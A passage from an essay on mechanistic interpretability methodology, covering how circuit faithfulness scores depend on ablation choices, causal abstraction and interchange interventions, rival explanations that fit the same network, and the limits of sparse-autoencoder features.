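- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
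- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then scored the name-completion circuit again. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. They find this worrying because this test best matches the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position, or when they took replacement activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average. Scores rose with the number of sentences in the average.

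The score even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took a percentage, while Miller and colleagues also tried taking a percentage for each sentence and averaging those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 98%. The second averages 75% and 1,000% to get 538%. In the actual data, a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, and many others were far from the average. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most individual sentences.

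Other work shows the same lack of a fixed scale. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) gives faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences. The choice of prompts matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes an automatically discovered circuit for name completion that scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. (Since even 0.07 is poor, this says little about how well a good circuit would transfer.)

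Some of these differences arise because researchers ask different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero, called zero ablation, destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit by that test, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it is unnecessary. Earlier researchers had judged three automated search methods against the circuit for zero ablation, although the methods used replacement from other inputs. When the methods and the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

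For name completion, zero ablation also tests the components that make the model write a name at all, which averages over similar sentences leave intact. An ontic theorist can accept this difference, because the choice of ablation helps to specify the contrast in Craver and Kaplan's definition of a complete explanation. But averaging over 100 sentences instead of 50, or dividing before averaging, seems to affect the measurement without changing the question about GPT-2 small that it is meant to answer. One practical response is to report more than one score, as the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) does for several ablation methods.

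### Comparing circuits with other circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers with known algorithms, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

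Three of the tests set an ideal standard. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the model's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to its original performance. For the minimality test, researchers add a random path to the circuit and assume that this path is useless. They then compare the effect of removing each of the circuit's own edges with the effect of removing an edge from the added path.

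| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit outperforms the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass | identical performance |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Choosing a later year (greater-than) | fail | fail | fail | 7% |
| Completing a Python docstring | fail | fail | pass in the main text, fail in an appendix | 10% |

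A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no significant deviation, so a bad circuit could pass if the test used too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error. Failed tests are more informative. About 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result on minimality, because they tested heads rather than edges and checked whether each head mattered after some suitable set of other heads had been removed.

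The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The name-completion circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits of that size often miss something essential, so the researchers had found more than an arbitrary piece of the network.

Removing a circuit turned out to be a less useful test. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the standard reasoning that a circuit is sufficient if it works alone and necessary if the rest of the model fails without it. But in that study, the rest of the model did badly whichever discovery method had produced the circuit, even though the circuits differed in quality. Shi and colleagues found that when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, ablating the name-completion circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. They conclude that a circuit's quality cannot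 be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of equally sized circuits on two measures. The first was a common faithfulness score, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. The second was behaviour on new prompts, measured for most tasks by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, and for the greater-than task by how often it chose a later year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measure.

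Among circuits from four automated methods, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method. For pairs of circuits made by editing the known greater-than circuit, the rate was 4.4% when the ablation replaced activations with those from other prompts and 53.4% when it replaced them with zeros. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score produced a later year about 26 percentage points less often on average.

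Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when its surroundings are ablated. A circuit may score well because it handles the replacement values well, not because it works as it does in the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the order in 96 of 100 selected cases of persistent misranking. The explanation is plausible, but their second measure also needs an ablation, since a circuit can't run without some value for its missing inputs. They used activations from other prompts and kept that choice fixed. They therefore compared two measures of an ablated network and did not directly observe how the circuit behaves in the intact one.

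In their data, the published name-completion circuit, which failed Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, gave the same answer as the model on 99% of new prompts. A circuit can do this and still fail the test if it usually picks the same name by a smaller margin than the model does.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many studies score edges loosely, keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected component, even those the search rejected. In their experiments on five models, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. They also found that repeated searches often returned different edges. However, three searches reported in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) had an average edge overlap of at least 0.86, so some searches are fairly repeatable.

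### Testing the algorithm as well as the circuit

All of these scores evaluate the subgraph, so a circuit could pass every test and still carry out a different algorithm from the one the paper describes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to test the claim about the algorithm.

They treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules that determine their values. An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm with a group of variables in the network, and translates the values of that group into values of the algorithm's variable. It ignores the network's remaining variables. The algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that the alignment can translate,

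$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and perform it on the algorithm.

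Their main example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and then checks whether the two results agree. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In another input, square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. Replacing the first input's result for that pair with this one changes the algorithm's answer to "true", because neither pair now counts as matching. If the network uses this algorithm, copying the activations of the aligned neurons from the second input's run into the first's should change the network's answer too.

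Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 ways to combine an original input with a source for one intermediate result. They set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it matched in every case. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the proportion of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

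$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\mathrm{out}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\right\}\right]$$

The expression in braces counts as 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over interventions.

The method could distinguish between the two accounts of the S-Inhibition Heads. We could take their activations from "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" and insert them into the run about Mary and John. If the heads carry the position of the repeated name, the model should avoid the first name, "Mary", and write "John". If they carry the name "Anna", which doesn't appear in the sentence about Mary and John, nothing should push the model towards "John".

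*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the high-level models in such tests as hypotheses about the algorithms a network implements. A realist can go further and say that causal abstraction defines what implementing an algorithm is. Realists think there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs, whether or not anyone has described it. That fact can't consist only in matching outputs, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs, or in matching activations, because a table of recorded activations would match too. Causal abstraction also requires the steps to depend on each other in the right way, and once the alignment is fixed, the network alone determines whether they do. It therefore makes precise Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the dependencies in a model correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

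The alignment is the weak point, since an algorithm can match too easily if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated translations. Partial matches also make implementation hard to define. If the accuracy is 90%, a realist has to say whether the network implements the algorithm, implements it to some degree, or implements a slightly different one. Geiger and colleagues leave the measure of approximation open and say that the right one depends on the situation. That suits the epistemic view better, because a description can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another.

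### What it means to have found a circuit

On the ontic view, the claim that Wang and colleagues found a circuit means that they located a part of GPT-2 small that was already producing the names. The claim can be false even if the scores are high, for example if the circuit can do the task in isolation but other components mostly produce the names in the intact model. The scores of 0.86 and 0.60 in the invented example would both be evidence about the same mechanism. Unless the two ablations correspond to different contrasts, at least one score must be misleading about how much that mechanism contributes to the task.

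On the epistemic view, researchers who say they have found a circuit are claiming to have built an adequate model of the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the network's performance, and they accept that the result depends on the method. The two scores then show how well the model works under two conditions, and neither has to be the real score. Experiments can still show that a model is inadequate, because one with the wrong heads would make wrong predictions about what happens when someone patches them.

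The evidence usually supports something weaker than either claim. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, circuit discovery establishes that the chosen ablation has an effect on the tested prompts, but not yet that the behaviour has a unique location. Researchers would also have to rule out other locations to show that they had located the mechanism. To show that their model was adequate, they would have to test it on prompts and interventions they had not used to build it, as Wang and colleagues did when they repeated both names.

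The Backup Name Mover Heads show how researchers' aims can affect what goes into a circuit. These heads move the name to the output only when the Name Movers are missing. Researchers have a good case for leaving them out if they want to locate what produces "Mary" in an ordinary run, but they have to include them if they want a model that also predicts the effects of ablation.

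## When incompatible explanations fit the same network

Researchers who disagree about the Backup Name Mover Heads may want different things from a circuit. The case is harder when they ask the same question and apply the same standard, but reach different explanations that all meet it. Their tests may be too weak to separate the explanations, the network may do the job in more than one way, or the explanations may be the same one in different words.

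### Identifiability

Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence singles out one answer. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we can't identify either number, however precisely we measure the sum. We need a different kind of fact, such as how much larger the first is than the second.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. Researchers choose the queries an explanation should answer, such as what the network would output if someone ablated a certain head. They also choose which explanations to consider and how to measure error. The average error of an explanation $e$ is then

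$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of queries, $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to a query $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer according to $e$, and $D$ measures the gap between the two. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researchers have declared irrelevant. If several explanations tie, they form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. Running the same tests on more sentences won't break the tie, because the tied explanations do equally well on all of them.

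Incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well for two main reasons. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between them. Someone who knows only that GPT-2 small writes "Mary" can't tell whether it discards the repeated name or works out the grammar. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which can find different sets of features in the same activations. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several paths, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. *Dead Salmons* recommends reducing underspecification by considering fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple ones, and reducing overdetermination by testing the network further, usually with better-targeted interventions.

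### Two units that do the same job

A very small network shows how overdetermination defeats the usual tests. Two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each copy an input $x$ that is either 0 or 1. The output is

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_1 + h_2 \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so $y$ always equals $x$. A researcher now looks for a circuit by zero ablation. With $h_2$ set to zero, the output depends only on $h_1$ and is still always right, so $\{h_1\}$ is a perfectly faithful circuit. It is also minimal, because with both units at zero the output never turns on. The same reasoning applies to $\{h_2\}$. The two circuits have no unit in common, and each passes both tests. A researcher who instead removed one unit at a time from the whole network would see no change either time, and might conclude that neither unit matters.

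A preference for simple explanations doesn't help us choose between $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that favoured one over the other would be arbitrary.

The researcher can distinguish between the explanations by turning a unit on instead of off. Suppose $x$ is 0 and we set $h_1$ to 1. The network outputs 1. If $h_2$ worked alone, the output would be 0, because $h_2$ is still 0. Setting $h_2$ to 1 instead similarly refutes the claim that $h_1$ works alone. Only the circuit containing both units gives the right answer every time, which shows that the units are redundant. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value each unit would have had on the other input. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also have revealed the mistake, because if we remove $h_1$ from both the network and the circuit $\{h_1\}$, only the network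 still works.

As long as some candidate answers every query correctly, adding queries can only eliminate candidates. We knew which queries to add here, but in a large network, redundant paths may be active only in some contexts, and according to *Dead Salmons*, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

### Backups that take over after ablation

In the two-unit network, there is no more reason to credit one unit with the output than the other. Language models are often more like Coffa's bridge, which the dynamite damaged and the bomb would have damaged a moment later. The Name Mover Heads normally write "Mary", and their backups take over only after an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair.

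In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model and gave examples in which a later attention layer then contributed much more to the output than it had in the intact model, partly making up for the loss. The other attention layers hardly changed. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form, so dropout can't explain the effect. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later layer only restores the output or also replaces the features that the ablated layer would have supplied.

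*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair when a single attention head is ablated. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right token, but replacing its activation lowers that logit by only 0.5. Other components must have made up the remaining 1.5. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on a million tokens of ordinary text, and the pattern held in models of other sizes and families. The repair was imperfect, so ablating a head still changed the output slightly but noticeably.

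Because of self-repair, a search that discards the components with the smallest effect when ablated will tend to discard heads with good backups, even if those heads contribute the most to the output in an ordinary run. Researchers can still identify what normally writes "Mary" by comparing what each head sends directly to the output before and after the ablation, much as Wang and colleagues did when they patched a head's direct route to the output.

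### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues examine how often incompatible explanations fit the same network equally well. They use networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. The first has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

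One neuron can fit more than one logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count every activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only those above 1.5. We can't tell from these activations which threshold matters for the rest of the network.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The team looked for ways to match the steps of each algorithm to neurons, and found 159 with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So even the kind of intervention that settled the two-unit case didn't distinguish between the two algorithms here.

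The team repeated the experiment on many networks trained to compute various gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal match to an algorithm. The numbers fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, which fits the team's expectation that a network with more to compute would use its parts more efficiently.

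They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, taken separately, contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, any of the 3,209 can complete it.

These totals overstate the number of competing explanations. The search counts two circuits as different even if one only adds a useless connection to the other, such as a 27th head in the name-completion circuit. The gates had to fit the neurons' activations but weren't tested with interventions, so many of the 45,543 interpretations may remain only because the evidence was limited. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and the 159 matches had already passed interchange interventions. These results are hard to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network contains a unique ur-explanation,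 unless that explanation is the whole computation.

### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

The search in the XOR network matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Researchers who use causal abstraction on larger networks usually allow more freedom. They translate a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates with a reversible map $\phi$, replace some of those coordinates with values from another input, and translate back:

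$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h))\big)$$

Researchers usually make the map linear, in effect a rotation, because they assume that networks store information along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens without it.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, as sentences are, and that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order. Each layer's activations must also differ from one input to the next, and for any given output, each layer must have activations that would produce it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can identify the network's input, compute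 the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and supply activations that make the network give that answer. The map itself does the algorithm's computation, which the researchers compare to an extreme form of overfitting.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in their experiments they also found the problem in networks that don't. They tested name completion with an algorithm that has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. They trained flexible maps on the middle layers of several Pythia models. Even when the models had random weights, which made them useless at the task, the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training. When the task was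 comparing two pairs of items, interchange-intervention accuracy exceeded 80% for a small network with random weights.

In practice, the maps could not fit everything. One algorithm for the pairs task stayed at around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. The name-completion maps also failed on sentences with names absent from their training data. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that a learned map will work on new cases.

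Linear maps gave better evidence, because their accuracy rose with the model's ability to do the task. This suggests the linear restriction is reasonable, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

One precaution is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. *Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. In the paper's own experiment, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on randomly initialized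 copies. This control can expose a method that would find an explanation in any network, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations that both pass it.

### Three readings of networks that multiply permutations

Rival explanations also sometimes fit equally well without anyone intending it. Between 2023 and 2024, three teams studied nearly identical networks and gave three different descriptions of what the networks computed.

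In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and output their product $ab$. Five items have 120 permutations, or reorderings, and multiplying two of them means applying one after the other. The full set of permutations forms a group under this operation.

They concluded that the networks use matrices. It is possible to assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every permutation $g$ so that multiplying the matrices mirrors multiplying the permutations. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation, which has nothing to do with representations in the philosophers' sense. On this reading, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

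$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $abc^{-1}$ leaves everything in place, which happens when $c$ is the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. Scores calculated from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs. Removing the part of the activations that corresponded to $\rho(ab)$ in the more important representation made the network do far worse than random guessing. Replacing the neurons with exact matrix entries reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%.

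Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) repeated the setup and looked more closely at individual neurons. Nearly every neuron divided the permutations into a few classes, called cosets, and responded almost identically to all the members of a class. One coset might contain all the permutations that put item 4 in first place. The contributions of $a$ and $b$ to a neuron cancel out when their product belongs to a particular coset, so when the neuron is active, the product must lie outside that coset. The network can work out the answer by combining many facts about which item is not in which place.

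The team tested this account on 128 networks. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons, accuracy fell to zero, but reversing both had no effect, as the account predicts. Each neuron normally sets negative values to zero. The networks did better when the neurons took the absolute value instead, which the team says the matrix account doesn't predict. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well, since a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula.

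Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how they work together. The matrices of a representation can permute a finite set of vectors, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron permute its corners. Each neuron's weights come from such a set. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron input with both the property Chughtai's team had noticed and the one Stander's team had noticed must have this form. The matrix account had left the multiplication step unexplained, and the coset account was compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would not work.

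They tested the accounts with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which uses an explanation to prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation gives a low bound, but never one above the network's true accuracy. The proof is useful only if it takes less work than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

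The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. For about half, it guaranteed nothing, and the team found that many of these networks did not fit the account, for example because they lacked some of the required combinations of vectors. The program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

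Wu and colleagues don't treat that zero as a refutation, since someone might write a better program for the coset account. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't be right and got results in the same direction, so passing these tests is only weak evidence. A high bound is stronger evidence, because it shows that the explanation captures enough of the network to guarantee its answers. But another explanation might support an equally good bound, so the proof doesn't show that the explanation is unique.

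The matrix and coset teams had each found a real property of the neurons but concluded more from it than the evidence supported, so their accounts were not two complete explanations that fitted equally well. Only a third study showed that the two properties belonged together, although all the weights had been available from the beginning.

### When two interpretations count as the same

Before counting rival explanations of a network, we need to know when two explanations are different. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying the algorithm.

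Their test creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then compares internal activations, using how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. With two such comparisons per round and $n$ rounds, let $s$ be the number of times a network is closer to its own variant. The score is

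$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

which is 1 when the two networks are indistinguishable in this way and 0 when each is always closer to its own variant.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on hand-built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list and two count its members. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a counting one scored only 0.01. For name completion, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

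The test appeals to both sides of the philosophical debate. Ontic theorists will like the idea that two networks can share a mechanism that nobody has described. But Sun and Toneva also show that what counts as the same interpretation depends on the level of detail we choose. Their measure works only if linear maps capture the differences that matter. It also compares networks with each other, so it would need some adaptation to settle a dispute between two explanations of a single network.

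### What an ontic theorist can say

The simplest ontic reply is that the redundancy is the mechanism. If a plane can fly on either of its two engines, we don't have two rival theories of how it flies. The circuits $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ each describe half of the mechanism, and the mistake was to present either half as the whole. The same reply works for self-repair, where the full mechanism includes heads that take over when others fail. It probably also accounts for some of the 85 circuits in the XOR network. But when two different algorithms can both be matched to a network, this reply doesn't show that the network runs both.

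Ontic theorists can ask for richer interventions to tell such explanations apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet, because only one is magnetized. We could similarly set the summing neuron's value to 1 and see whether later neurons respond more as they would to 0 or to 2. *Dead Salmons* presents identifiability as something realists should want, since recovering the network's true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Richer interventions resolve the two-unit case completely, but they only reduce the number of matches for the XOR network, where 159 remained after interchange interventions.

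An unrestricted alignment map can accommodate every intervention that uses values from other inputs, so better interventions don't get around the theorem about these maps. Researchers have to restrict the map instead. An ontic theorist could justify a restriction to linear maps by saying that networks store information along directions, a claim about the world that may be false for some features. Someone with epistemic priorities could say that people find linear maps easier to follow. Only the ontic reason supports the conclusion that an algorithm which fits under a linear map is the one the network runs. Even without assuming linearity, an ontic theorist can insist that the network, not the map, should do the computing. Random networks and unfamiliar names are useful for testing whether it does.

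When a tie remains, researchers can report what the tied explanations have in common. In the two-unit network, before anyone turns a unit on, they can report that either unit is enough. In the dispute about permutations, the third account kept the properties that the first two teams had found in the neurons, but not their conclusions about how the neurons combine. A neuron that fits both AND and OR may compute a sum, which both labels roughly describe. But reporting what is shared helps little when almost any explanation fits, because all the algorithms that align with a network under unrestricted maps give the same outputs but need not have anything else in common.

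### Why several good models may be enough

On the epistemic view, a tie between explanations is less surprising. Chemists use different models of water for different purposes, and nobody thinks they should keep only one. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control a network.

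This suits the permutation networks fairly well. Even before the third study, the matrix account was useful for comparing networks trained on different groups, and the coset account was useful for predicting the effect of changes to the neurons. But different purposes can't justify the competing explanations of the XOR network, because the team held the purpose and the method of simplification fixed. Someone who accepts several of those explanations has to say that they are equally good for the same purpose.

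That can be true, but it doesn't support the algorithms that fitted random networks. Bokulich, Wright and van Eck all require explanations to get something right about the world, and a model with random weights has no method of completing names for the algorithm to describe. The alignment also failed on new names, so it didn't predict well either.

How people use the explanation also matters. In the two-unit network, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ predict the output equally well as long as nobody intervenes on the network. An engineer who trusted either explanation and wanted to keep the output off would disable one unit and find that the output still turned on.

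## Explaining a network through a more readable substitute

The engineer with the two-unit network knew what each unit did, but researchers often can't say what a given neuron in a language model does, because many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) mentions a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. If that is right, researchers won't find the readable units by examining neurons one at a time. They therefore began training a second network on the activations of the first and studying the second network's units instead.

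### Rewriting activations as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a network, written as a list of numbers $x$, and rebuilds them from a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ It computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each direction, which is zero for most of them, and adds up the results:

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

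Here $b$ is a constant, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, which is whatever the sum misses. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature. In the simplest version, training tries to make the following quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term grows with the error and the second with the total strength of the active features. (The directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the strengths without using fewer features, just by stretching the directions.)

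The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized. Raising it gives fewer active features per token and a larger error. Researchers set it partly by what they can read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and aimed for low hundreds of active features per token, because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable results. So even before anyone looks at a feature, an epistemic norm has influenced which features exist.

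The error is as much a part of the network's activations as the features are, and later layers use both. It isn't necessarily noise, because if the dictionary is too small to include some rare concept, that concept ends up in the error without a label.

The features don't come with labels. A researcher or a language model writes a short description of each one, based on passages of text that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. In arithmetic, they could check their own labels by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had concluded from passages of text that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most topics don't allow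 such a check, and Ameisen and colleagues expect their labels to be worse there.

### Readable features that may not be the network's own

Even with perfect labels and no error, a dictionary may divide things up differently from the network. Suppose a network represents each of four drawings with two numbers. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, so a red square is (1, 1). One dictionary has a direction for each colour and each shape, and rebuilds the red square from two features, "red" and "square", each with strength 1. Another has a direction for each of the four drawings, and rebuilds the red square from a single feature with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4.

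Both dictionaries have four features and make no errors. The second has the lower penalty, 1.4 compared with 2. But if the next layer uses only the colour, the first dictionary is closer to what the network does. Someone who had only the second would find that "red square" and "red circle" lead to the same output, but might not notice that the output depends only on colour.

Large dictionaries have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They had been using labels of the form "say X", so they looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Features also tended to become narrower as the dictionary grew.

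Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues for the conclusion that such features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and add that the features are underdetermined as mechanisms. They also cite a 2026 study of separately trained autoencoders, in which individual features could be unstable while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. The two dictionaries for the drawings likewise cover the same plane. A realist could take this as evidence that the subspace is the real structure and each dictionary is one way of describing it, but people can interpret a feature such as "red" much more easily than a plane.

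A feature can also be readable without reflecting anything the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network still starts from the same numbers whenever the word "digital" occurs, and its layers may preserve much of the structure already in the text. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature for "digital" whose label correctly describes the input, even though the network has no learned computation to explain. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but we can't identify them from a high average readability score.

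### Replacing part of the network

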